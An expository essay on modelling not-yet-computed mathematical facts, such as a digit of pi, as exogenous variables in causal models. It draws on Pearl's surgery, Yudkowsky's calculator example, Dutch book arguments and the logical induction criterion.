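# Treating not-yet-computed logical facts as exogenous random variables for a bounded reasoner

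## Causal surgery, and why a mathematical fact resists it

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the brakes had held, the car would have stopped." Causal models give such statements a precise meaning. The modeller writes down how each quantity depends on the others, cuts one quantity off from whatever normally sets it, gives it a new value and works out what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop the method. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) notes that it grew out of the equation systems of econometricians in the 1940s and 1950s.

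People ask what would have happened if a car's brakes had failed, and they ask the same kind of question about mathematical facts. For example, they ask what a program would have printed if the 87,653rd digit of pi had been a 7, even though that digit could not have been different. Such questions matter in decision theory, the study of rational choice, because the programs, predictors and other agents that a person deals with often act on results that she has not worked out. One proposal is that a reasoner with limited computing power may treat a mathematical fact she has not yet computed the way a causal model treats the weather, as an outside factor that has a probability and that she may set to any value.

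### Structural causal models

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, models a fire in a room with three variables, each equal to 1 or 0. M is 1 if someone strikes a match, O is 1 if the room has oxygen, and F is 1 if a fire starts. The equation for F sets it to 1 if M = 1 and O = 1, and to 0 otherwise. Two further variables, U₁ and U₂, represent the circumstances that determine whether oxygen is present and whether someone strikes the match, so O = U₁ and M = U₂.

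That is a complete structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a set of exogenous variables, a set of endogenous variables, one function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The exogenous variables (here U₁ and U₂) are those that no equation in the model determines. The endogenous variables (here O, M and F) get their values from the equations. The equations are deterministic, so the exogenous values fix all the others, and all the uncertainty is in the distribution over U.

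An exogenous variable can have causes that the model leaves out. Something led that person to strike a match, and a larger model that included her smoking habit would make U₂ endogenous. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) describes exogenous variables as representing factors outside the control of the model, meaning that the modeller wrote no equations for them. The proposal about pi relies on the modeller being free to choose which variables have equations.

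It also relies on the common assumption that the exogenous variables are independent, so that learning one gives no information about the rest. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of a Markovian model and also requires that each endogenous variable depend directly on at most one exogenous variable. Ibeling and Icard (2020) note in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* that, under these two conditions, every variable is independent of everything not downstream of it, given the values of its immediate causes. This is the graphical form of the Markov condition. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses the name in the sense that matters for mathematical facts, which is that the model's sources of uncertainty must be independent, so that the arrows in the graph account for every correlation.

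His example of a breach involves dice. Someone rolls a die, seals the number in two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune, where two people each roll another die and add it to the number inside. A diagram with no link between the two sites wrongly treats the sums as independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope held at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Adding the first roll as a variable with arrows to both sums fixes the diagram, because the remaining uncertainties are then independent.

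### Surgery and the three-step counterfactual

To perform an intervention, written do(X = x), the modeller replaces the equation for X with X = x, leaves every other equation alone and recomputes the variables downstream of X. Pearl calls this a "mini-surgery" in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*.

Setting a variable differs from learning its value, as a dice game in Bareinboim and colleagues shows. X is the sum of two dice, and Y is the first minus the second. A player who learns that X = 2 knows that both dice show 1, so Y = 0. If someone instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the model represents this as surgery that sets X = 2. The dice keep their distribution, so the probability that Y = 0 remains 1/6.

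Many counterfactuals also take account of what in fact happened, and for these Pearl gives three steps. First use the evidence e to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables. Then perform the surgery. Then recompute the outcome in the altered model, using the updated probabilities. In one formula:

P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · 1[Yₓ(u) = y]

Here u ranges over the possible settings of the exogenous variables, Yₓ(u) is the value Y takes in the altered model under setting u, and the bracket equals 1 if that value is y and 0 otherwise.

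To see the steps at work, let two fair coins decide whether the room holds oxygen and whether someone strikes the match, as Pearl does for illustration. Surgery alone, do(M = 1), gives a fire with probability 1/2, the chance of oxygen. Add the evidence that no fire broke out. Of the four equally likely combinations this rules out only the one with both match and oxygen. Oxygen is present in one of the remaining three, so the probability that a struck match would have started a fire is 1/3. (Pearl's formal definition also conditions on nobody having struck the match. With independent coins that extra evidence brings the figure back to 1/2, because the unstruck match already accounts for the missing fire.)

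If the second coin instead always lands the same way as the first, surgery alone still gives 1/2, but the counterfactual falls to 0, because the absence of fire now means the absence of oxygen. The equation for the fire and the probabilities for each coin are unchanged, but U₁ and U₂ are no longer independent. Anyone who treats a digit of pi as exogenous therefore has to say what it is independent of.

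Surgery also makes it possible to suppose something that contradicts an observation. If nobody struck a match, one set of equations cannot satisfy both that observation and the supposition that someone did. Pearl remarks that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the structural definition in 1966, but they had no operation for wiping out an equation and could not reconcile the two. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that, with surgery, the actual and hypothetical cases share the same background u and differ by an altered causal law.

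### Setting an exogenous variable

Nothing so far lets the modeller set U itself. Bareinboim and colleagues, Ibeling and Icard, and *Abstracting Causal Models* all define interventions only on endogenous variables, and an exogenous variable has no equation to delete. Pearl, however, allows any variable in the "if" clause of a counterfactual. To handle the claim that an employer would have hired a woman had she been a man, he adds a fictitious equation, Gender = u_g, and then removes it.

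The general way to intervene on an exogenous variable U is to add a node X with the equation X = U and make the downstream variables depend on X instead of U. Ibeling and Icard use a small example in which U is a fair coin, X = U and Y = X. Under do(X = 1), Y is certain to equal 1, while U is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The intervention removes the equation X = U, so X and U can differ. The modeller has to decide which variables depend on X, because any variable that still depends directly on U keeps its old value.

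### One possible value

The value of the digit of pi follows from the definition of pi and doesn't depend on any U, so its natural equation in a causal model is a constant. The model therefore can't represent uncertainty about the digit, and neither can ordinary probability theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows why. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, and must give each of the other nine digits probability 0.

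Someone whose probabilities are consistent with logic already knows every consequence of what she believes, including every theorem. This property is called logical omniscience, and *Logical Induction* (2016) dates complaints about it at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

For such a reasoner, the usual ways of supposing that the digit is something else fail. Conditioning on a claim A means dividing by P(A), and for an impossible A that gives 0/0. Plain logic fails too, because a contradiction implies anything. If the digit is 4, then "if it is a 7, the program prints 7" and "if it is a 7, the program prints 3" are both true. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show that this can lead to a bad decision. They describe a program that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. Given enough time, it finds a proof that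 taking the ten yields nothing. The program takes the five because of this proof, which is valid only because the program takes the five.

Surgery at least avoids the 0/0. If we delete the equation that makes the digit a 4 and set the digit to 7, the remaining equations still have a solution. But the deleted equation was a theorem. The equation for M in the fire model described a mechanism that could have worked differently while the chemistry of fire stayed the same, whereas a digit of pi is tied to the rest of arithmetic. A second program that computes pi by another formula still outputs 4 for that digit. So anyone who changes the digit has to specify which other facts stay fixed. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they disagree over whether any counterpossible is more than trivially true.

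### The proposal

No actual reasoner is logically omniscient. A bounded reasoner has limited time and memory and does not know all the consequences of her beliefs. She can know the full definition of pi without knowing its 87,653rd digit. *Logical Induction* separates this logical uncertainty, about what a known computation will output, from empirical uncertainty about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that a good reasoner gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit is a 7 if she has no efficient way of guessing it. They construct a process, the logical inductor, whose probabilities have this property. The digit is "uncomputed" only in relation to the reasoner, since a laptop could compute it in moments.

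The proposal represents the digit by an exogenous variable U whose distribution reflects the reasoner's ignorance, with probability 10% on each value from 0 to 9. A second variable X is a copy of U (X = U), and everything that depends on the digit is computed from X. She answers "what if the digit had been a 7?" by applying do(X = 7), which sets X to a value that nothing she knows rules out.

Suppose a machine computes the digit X and pays $100 if it is a 7, provided the machine works, which has an independent probability of 0.9. Before the reasoner sees any evidence, do(X = 7) gives a payment with probability 0.9. She then learns that the machine paid nothing. That outcome had probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the probability that the machine worked and paid nothing was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the probability that it works is now 0.81/0.91, or about 0.89. With X set to 7, the machine would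 have paid with probability 0.89. Meanwhile, her probability that the digit is actually a 7 has dropped from 0.10 to about 0.01. She can still give the counterfactual a definite probability, although she now almost entirely disbelieves its "if" clause, which may be mathematically impossible.

Yudkowsky took much of this step when he proposed adding a variable to causal diagrams for the unknown result of a computation. His example was two distant calculators about to display the same product. He identified the Markov property as the main assumption at risk.

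The method's usefulness depends on three questions. The first is whether the surgery is coherent when the value it sets may contradict arithmetic. The second is whether its answers are stable, or whether the 0.89 no longer holds once the reasoner computes further and finds that the digit is a 4. The third is what the answers depend on besides the mathematics, since someone had to choose the variables, the probabilities and the equations to be held fixed.

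The reasoner first chooses which unfinished computations to represent as variables and assigns each one probabilities. She then checks that these variables are independent of one another and of the model's other exogenous variables. Next she intervenes, updates the model as she computes more, and uses the results to decide.

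## Choosing which unfinished computations get a variable

Any situation involves far more unfinished computations than a reasoner could list, and most of them need no variable. Yudkowsky holds that a computation needs one whenever more than one physical process carries it out. The processes' results will match, even after the reasoner has observed everything physical they have in common. His example of two distant calculators shows why a graph of physical causes can't represent this.

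### Two calculators, one product

Two calculators, one in Outer Mongolia and one on Neptune, will each display the product 678 × 987 at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines and is satisfied that each will multiply the numbers correctly. She has not done the multiplication herself, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 0.5 (what justifies those probabilities is a separate question).

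An observer who is sure that two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both work should give probability 0.5 to both screens showing 669186 and 0 to Mongolia showing 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. The obvious causal graph gives each outcome 0.25 instead. In that graph, arrows run from the factory F, which built both machines and explains why they are alike, to their physical states, C_M and C_N, and from each state to that machine's display, O_M or O_N. The observer has already inspected C_M and C_N, so learning more about the factory would tell her nothing new about the displays. Her remaining uncertainty must enter through a separate error term for each display. The Markov condition requires those terms to be independent, so the probability of each outcome is 0.5 × 0.5.

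Perhaps the graph merely lacks the right physical cause. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, rules this out with a variant in which the builders have never been in contact. Mayan engineers make a multiplying device out of cords and pegs, cartographers in Song Dynasty China automate the abacus, and both feed in 758439 × 990452. Altair then adds a catch-all variable c for any physical influence that the two machines might share. Write s₁ and s₂ for the states of the machines and o₁ and o₂ for their outputs. If c affects the outputs only through the states, then

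P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) · P(o₂ | s₂) · [Σ_c P(s₁ | c) P(s₂ | c) P(c)] / P(s₁, s₂)

The sum in brackets equals P(s₁, s₂), so it cancels with the denominator and leaves P(o₁ | s₁) · P(o₂ | s₂). The outputs are therefore independent given the states, whatever c is. Someone who knows both states and then reads an odd third digit on the Chinese machine would still assign probability 0.5 to an even third digit on the Mayan one.

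In Yudkowsky's dice example, the number in the envelopes explains the whole correlation between the two sums, so anyone who has seen that number has no reason to expect any further correlation. The observer of the calculators, by contrast, has seen everything physical and still expects the displays to match.

She also can't treat both displays as a single variable. Altair points out that one machine might have a faulty carry mechanism, so the displays can differ. Nor can she declare the two error terms correlated. Yudkowsky rejects this for the dice because the model is then no longer Markovian and its graph no longer determines a probability distribution.

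### The abstract result node

Yudkowsky's repair is to add one variable, O_P, for the output of the computation 678 × 987 as such. It is an abstract result node, distinct from any device that displays the result. The full model has six equations:

- F = f₁(u₁), the factory
- C_M = f₂(F), the state of the calculator in Mongolia
- C_N = f₃(F), the state of the calculator on Neptune
- O_P = f₄(u₄), the result of the computation
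- O_M = f₅(O_P, C_M), the display in Mongolia
- O_N = f₆(O_P, C_N), the display on Neptune

The exogenous variables u₁ and u₄ are independent, so the Markov condition holds again. All of the observer's doubt about the product is in u₄, whose distribution gives each candidate probability 0.5. A working calculator displays the value of O_P, so both screens show 669186 with probability 0.5 and never disagree. O_P has the same relation to u₄ as X had to U in the digit-of-pi example, so surgery can act on O_P.

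Yudkowsky tests the two graphs by asking which bets a sensible person would take. The table adds the probability of winning under each graph.

| Bet wins if | Price | Prize | Without O_P | With O_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | $2.10 | 0.75 | 1 |

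The two graphs give the same values for the first two bets, as they would for any bet on a single display, but they differ on the joint bets. Someone using the physical graph would value the third bet at $25, although it can't win. She would turn down the fourth, which Yudkowsky calls free money, because she would expect it to return only about $1.58.

### What the node stands for

O_P is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly. The observer can learn its value only from something physical that depends on it, such as one of the displays, a hand calculator, figures on paper or a calculation in her own head. Yudkowsky gives an example in an earlier post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An observer who sees a calculator on Venus show 56,088 as the answer to 123 × 456 becomes confident that the abstract node for this product has that value, and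 she therefore expects a calculator on Mars to show the same figure.

When the devices are unreliable, the abstract node and the displays can have different probabilities. Suppose three calculators have worked out the same sum, and the answer is equally likely beforehand to be 17 or 18. Each calculator is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and otherwise shows the other number. They show 17, 17 and 18. This pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the answer is 17, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is 18. The abstract node therefore has probability 0.081/0.090 = 0.9 of being 17, while the third display is certainly 18. A fourth calculator of the same kind would show 17 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

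The 0.9 depends on the calculators' errors being independent. If the first two calculators contain the same chip and always fail together, their two readings count as one, and the node goes back to 0.5. The model then needs an ordinary physical variable for the chip as well as the abstract one for the sum.

Surgery on the two kinds of variable also has different effects. Sticking a paper 18 over the first calculator's screen changes only that display and gives no evidence about the sum, whereas setting the abstract node to 18 changes what every working calculator shows.

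Yudkowsky argues that a graph with an arrow from "the result of 678 × 987" to a screen represents the reasoner's uncertainty, which follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about causes does. He denies making any claim about the independent existence of computations, although the arrow may seem to imply that arithmetic physically affects the screen. He argues that physics has no fundamental object called a calculator either, and a graph with a node labelled "calculator" still gives good predictions. He describes uncertainty about computations as uncertainty about "impossible possible worlds", which may contradict logic in ways the reasoner can't yet detect.

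He also leaves the prior on O_P open, and suggests that for now one can "ask a human mathematician". Altair likewise takes the prior from some other reasoning process and lists the general question as unsolved. The choice of prior doesn't matter for the calculators, as long as it gives both candidates a positive probability, because the displays are then independent in the physical graph and identical in the repaired one.

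### One computation or several

The observer has to decide which results share a node. Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm, which he describes as a template for computations. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm. Fixing X at 987 and the input at 678 gives a computation, which has the same output wherever anyone performs it. A single node for "multiplication" would wrongly tie together a calculator working on 678 × 987 and another working on 678 × 978.

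How a device reaches its result matters less than which function it computes. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take the shared item to be a mathematical function, whose implementations agree for logical rather than causal reasons. Yudkowsky's example is the schoolboy Gauss, who was told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw at once that the answer was 5050. The long method and the shortcut take different steps but provably give the same answer. Yudkowsky's rule is that if A provably holds exactly when B does, they have the same probability and may as well share a node.

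Many mathematical facts are related more loosely than that. If A implies B but B does not imply A, the two can have different probabilities, so they need separate nodes that constrain each other. Yudkowsky doubts that causal graphs can handle this well. In a causal chain from A through B and C to D, noise can enter at every step, so someone who knows A can still learn about D by observing C. If instead A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then proving A settles D, and observing C adds nothing.

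Yudkowsky's example of an approximate result is a Predictor who forecasts the choice of a person called Andy and gets about one forecast in a thousand wrong. Andy's deliberation gets an abstract node, as does any computation with several instances, and Yudkowsky builds his decision theory on this step. He then draws an arrow from that node to an ordinary physical variable for the Predictor's forecast, with a probability of error attached. The forecast would need its own abstract node only if several devices were computing it.

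A test for prime numbers has the same structure. The Rabin–Miller test, which Yudkowsky mentions in this connection, checks a number against randomly chosen bases. A composite number passes each check with probability at most 1/4, so the chance that it passes ten independent checks is below one in a million. A node for "this number is prime" with an arrow to the test result correctly represents this relationship, although both facts are in a sense mathematical.

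A modeller can leave out detail in both the outputs and the inputs of a computation. Altair tracks only whether the third digit of the product is odd or even, so his node has two values instead of one for every possible product. That is fine for a bet on the third digit but useless for a bet on the fourth. A modeller can also ignore inputs that make no difference. If the Predictor simulates Andy in a room with blue walls and the real Andy sits in a room with green ones, the inputs differ, so strictly these are different computations. Yudkowsky still expects them to end in the same choice, provided that Andy doesn't know that the colour distinguishes the real room from the simulated ones. This is a judgement about Andy, not a theorem. If a trivial disturbance could change Andy's choice, using a single node for both computations would overstate how often they agree.

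Sometimes the reasoner doesn't know which computation a device is carrying out. Yudkowsky handles this with what he calls a gating variable. In his example, a gene determines which of two decision procedures a person follows. Neither procedure's output depends on the gene, so no arrow leads from the gene to the abstract nodes for those outputs.

The same method allows another explanation of the calculator that showed 18. It may have worked correctly, with someone typing in 9 + 9 where the others had 8 + 9. The two explanations fit the displays equally well but give different counterfactuals. Suppose the right answer to 8 + 9 is 17, and we set the node for 8 + 9 to 18. If the third calculator made an error, its equation makes it show whichever of the two numbers is wrong, which would now be 17. If it was adding 9 and 9, it would still show 18.

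### Recognising the same computation

Altair says a mature version of the method would find every variable in a large causal network that is the result of a calculation, group those that come from the same calculation, and give each group an abstract node as a parent. The grouping is the hard part, and he concedes that nobody has an algorithm for it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate model of the world consists of molecules, and nothing in it marks a group of molecules as an algorithm. The reasoner must first separate algorithms from the physical processes that implement them, and then recognise when two algorithms are the same, even if one is written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obfuscated. Soares and Fallenstein know of methods for something loosely similar only in restricted settings.

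Detecting every exact copy of an algorithm would not be enough to build the right graph. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a player who makes the same move as his opponent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The right graph derives his move from the opponent's algorithm and a random variable. Other programs may correlate with the algorithm without referring to it, or may rely on an imperfect model of it, and Soares and Fallenstein have no general account of how these programs' outputs would change with the algorithm's.

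Part of the difficulty is permanent, because Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. A reasoner can always test two particular computations that both finish by running them and comparing the outputs, but then she has no uncertainty about their outputs left to represent. The useful cases are those where she can see that two computations must agree without knowing what they will produce, as with Gauss's sum or the inspected calculators.

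In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects to functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares defend, because he thinks there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that differs from an ordinary one only in showing a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't, and omitting it when the ordinary one does. The two machines compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing in different notation if the sign marks positive numbers in that country.

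This matters little for predicting displays. Whichever reading the observer prefers, she can use one node and an equation that flips the sign for the foreign machine, and she will expect the right symbols on both screens. She also needs no theory of implementation to see that two machines she has inspected will both multiply 678 by 987. MacAskill's objection is stronger when the answer depends on surgery, because she then has to say whether changing the result of one machine's computation changes the other's, and she can't determine that from the displays alone.

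Yudkowsky concedes in his earlier post that learning the structure of an unknown causal network is extremely hard, that existing methods could learn only small networks, and that adding logical uncertainty makes the problem harder. He relies on people to draw the graph, so the method currently takes the grouping of computations as an input, much as it takes the prior.

### How a wrong choice shows up

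If the graph has no node for a shared computation, results that depend on it look like a coincidence. Suppose the observer uses the physical graph for ten different multiplications, each with two equally likely answers. The graph gives the two calculators a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten, but they will agree on all of them. Yudkowsky compares this to coins tossed in two distant places that land the same way a thousand times in a row, a correlation that nobody would be content to leave unexplained.

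Merging two computations that can differ causes the opposite failure. Suppose one calculator computes 678 × 987 and another computes 678 × 978, but the observer uses the same node for both products. If she trusts both calculators completely, her model gives probability 0 to their showing different answers. When they do, she has to condition on an event of probability 0, and her model leaves the resulting probabilities undefined.

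Splitting one computation into two independent nodes allows worlds where one working calculator gives 669186 for 678 × 987 and another gives 669168. Yudkowsky holds that a reasoner should never imagine a world she can see is contradictory. He applies this standard to his own arrow for approximate predictors, which he calls somewhat ad hoc. He would discard the arrow and look for something better if someone found a case where it led to a visibly inconsistent world, or gave a high probability to a world the reasoner can know is improbable.

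An arrow that points the wrong way can pass all these tests. Let A be a computation with two equally likely results and let B be a forecast that matches A 80% of the time. A graph with an arrow from A to B and one with an arrow from B to A can give the same probability to every combination of results, so no series of observations favours either. But if surgery sets B to a particular result, the probability that A has that result stays at 0.5 in the first graph and rises to 0.8 in the second.

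With physical variables, an experimenter can find out which graph is right by changing B and watching A. For computations, Yudkowsky instead asks what would happen if one changed a parameter in Andy's algorithm. The Predictor's simulation would also change, whereas changing the simulation would not change Andy. But by Yudkowsky's own definition, an algorithm with a different parameter is a different computation from the one the node represents.

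## Putting a probability on a result that is already fixed

The 87,653rd digit of pi has the same value every time someone computes it. People who think of probability as a feature of chance processes, such as dice rolls or radioactive decay, may conclude that the digit has no probability, or that its true value has probability 1 and the other nine have 0. If they are right, the proposal fails before any surgery, because it starts by giving each possible value a probability of 10%.

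Yudkowsky's reply rests partly on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability describes what a reasoner knows about a thing and isn't a property of the thing itself. If someone tosses a coin and covers it, the result is already fixed, but a person who hasn't seen it can reasonably give heads a probability of 0.5. On this view, a reasoner can also assign probabilities to the uncomputed digit. Altair takes the same view of the unknown product in his example of the two ancient calculators.

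With the coin, heads and tails are both consistent with everything the person knows, but nine of the ten possible values for the digit contradict the definition of pi, which the reasoner knows. She therefore needs a reason to think that her uncertainty about the digit should follow the laws of probability. Altair assumes that it should.

The traditional reason comes from betting. The philosopher Frank Ramsey measured a person's degrees of belief by the odds at which she would bet. He and the statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that if those odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets called a Dutch book. She accepts each bet as fair, but together they lose her money whatever happens. Yudkowsky's bets on the two calculators use the same idea.

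### Betting against someone who knows the answer

Suppose the digit is a 4. A reasoner who gives each value 10% should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit sells her that ticket and keeps the 10 cents. He also buys from her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 4, and makes another 90 cents. She has lost $1 and would have lost it in every logically possible world, so her 10% is irrational by de Finetti's standard. The only prices that protect her from a sure loss are $1 for the ticket on 4 and nothing for the others.

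Garrabrant and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a bettor if he knows just one logical fact that she doesn't. She would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book. So the classical argument, taken literally, forbids putting 10% on the digit.

Part of the argument still holds if the bookmaker knows no more about pi than she does, because he knows that the digit has exactly one value. If her ten prices add up to $1.20, he sells her all ten tickets, pays out $1 on one of them and makes 20 cents without computing the digit. If they add up to 80 cents, he buys all ten and again makes 20 cents. So her prices have to be consistent with the logical relations that a bookmaker with her resources could find. But she could price the 7 at 91 cents and the other nine values at 1 cent each,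 which adds up to $1.

### Reasons for ten per cent

The simplest way to choose among the remaining prices is the principle of indifference, under which a reasoner with no grounds for favouring any case gives all of them the same probability. This takes almost no computation and gives each digit a probability of 10%. But the answer depends on how she divides up the cases. If she lists only "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7", each gets a probability of one-half.

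Whether a probability is reasonable also depends on how hard the reasoner has looked for grounds. Yudkowsky's observer gives one-half to each of 669186 and 669168 as the value of 678 × 987. Casting out nines can't distinguish them, because it uses only the sum of the digits and both numbers have the same digits. But the factors end in 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6 and the answer is 669186. Her one-half is reasonable only if she hasn't done this small multiplication.

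A frequency is a better basis for the probability. *Logical Induction* traces to the statistician Leonard Savage, in 1967, the requirement that a reasoner who knows nothing relevant to a mathematical claim should give it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. About a tenth of the computed digits of pi are 7s, so she should give 10% to the claim that a digit she hasn't computed is a 7. She still has to decide which claims are similar. For example, 678 × 987 is a product of two three-digit numbers, and the last digits of such products vary. It is also a product of a number ending in 8 and a number ending in 7, and those products always end in 6.

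### Coherence for a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker laws of probability in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), based on what a person knows instead of what follows from it. On his account, a claim is possible for a person unless she knows it is false, and she may know A and know that A implies B without yet having concluded B.

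Suppose that whenever one program reports an error, a second program prints 0, but the reasoner hasn't noticed this. She assigns probability 0.3 to the first program reporting an error and 0.2 to the second printing 0. This violates the ordinary laws of probability, because the first claim implies the second and so can't be more probable. According to Hacking, she makes no mistake until she learns of the implication, and then she has to make the two numbers consistent.

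*Logical Induction* objects that such proposals leave open what her probabilities should have been before the proof. They give no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.03, and the implication doesn't determine whether she should raise the 0.2 or lower the 0.3 afterwards.

Haim Gaifman developed a related idea in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited collection of sentences and their combinations by "and", "or" and "not". The probabilities only have to be coherent given the logical relations she can deduce with her limited resources. For the digit of pi, she needs ten sentences, one for each value, and must know that exactly one is true.

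A finite collection of facts fits a causal model well, because a model has only finitely many variables. But the work can grow quickly, because twenty yes-or-no facts with no known connections have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Coherence within the collection doesn't determine the individual probabilities, so she still needs a frequency or some other reason for the 10%.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

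*Logical Induction* builds on the idea of a bookmaker with limited resources. It replaces the bookmaker with a trader who has limited computing time, and requires only that the reasoner avoid losing money without limit.

On day n, a deductive process gives the reasoner a finite list of established sentences, which includes every sentence from earlier days. For example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

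Each day she also sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and this price is her probability that the sentence is true. If she sets a price of 0.10 for "the digit is a 7", anyone may buy or sell, for 10 cents, a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A trader is a rule that produces a list of purchases and sales for each day. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in amounts proportional to the gap. It needs no information about whether the sentence is true. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

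A trader's orders may depend on every price so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with the prices. This rule is needed because of sentences like one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly would buy that sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would stop it from trading. If its orders vary continuously, it does nothing at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells.

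**Exploitation.** A labelling assigns true or false to every sentence. On day n, the allowed labellings are those that agree with that day's list and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each one gives a value to the trader's shares and cash, even though some contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. The trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days and all allowed labellings, have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound.

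Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining labelling, so the trader has gained at least $5 even if neither A nor B is ever proved. If the trader can keep buying at these prices forever, it exploits the prices.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. *Logical Induction* proves that one exists for every deductive process. Its algorithm pools the orders of a growing collection of traders, keeps each trader to a budget, and searches each day for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

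This is how the reasoner escapes Eells's objection. The bookmaker who knows that the digit is a 4 still makes his $1, but a single profit doesn't count as exploitation under the criterion. The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices on day 23 to 0. So the criterion alone doesn't fix the price of "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" on any particular day. Its guarantees concern infinite families of claims.

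### The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies

One of these guarantees covers sequences that look random to the reasoner. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient procedure can write down, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. A weighting is a sequence of numbers w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. A weighting made of 0s and 1s selects some of the sentences. Only weightings that an efficient procedure can produce matter here, and the weights may depend continuously on the market's prices.

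Let Thm(φᵢ) be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is not. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

lim (n → ∞) [ Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ · Thm(φᵢ) ] / [ Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ ] = p

In other words, no efficient way of picking sentences out, even by watching the prices, produces a selection whose long-run share of truths differs from p. The theorem is that if the sequence has this property, then

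Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth sentence on day n.

*Logical Induction* uses the example of the sentences "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In the usual version of the function, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. The sentences are easy to write down but, from the fourth on, infeasible to check. If their truth values are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. The price of each sentence still eventually goes to 0 or 1, once the reasoner has the resources to settle it.

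The digit positions have to be enormous because an efficient trader can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n. If the nth sentence were about the nth digit, the trader would know the answer by day n, and the price on that day would have to approach $1 for a true sentence or $0 for a false one, instead of 10 cents.

The proof constructs a trader that would profit from any other price. Suppose claims that are true a tenth of the time keep selling for 6 cents. The trader buys whenever the price is low, holding at most one share in total on claims that are still undecided. Its purchases are one of the permitted weightings, so a tenth of the shares it buys must pay out in the long run. A thousand shares cost about $60 and bring in about $100. In general, if prices fall short of p by more than ε infinitely often, the trader's worth is eventually at least −1 + (ε/4) × (the number of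 shares it has bought). Its worth is therefore bounded below but not above, which contradicts the criterion. If prices are too high, a trader can profit in the same way by selling.

### What pi would have to be like

Mathematicians suspect that pi is normal, meaning that each digit makes up a tenth of its expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody has proved this, or even that 7 appears infinitely often.

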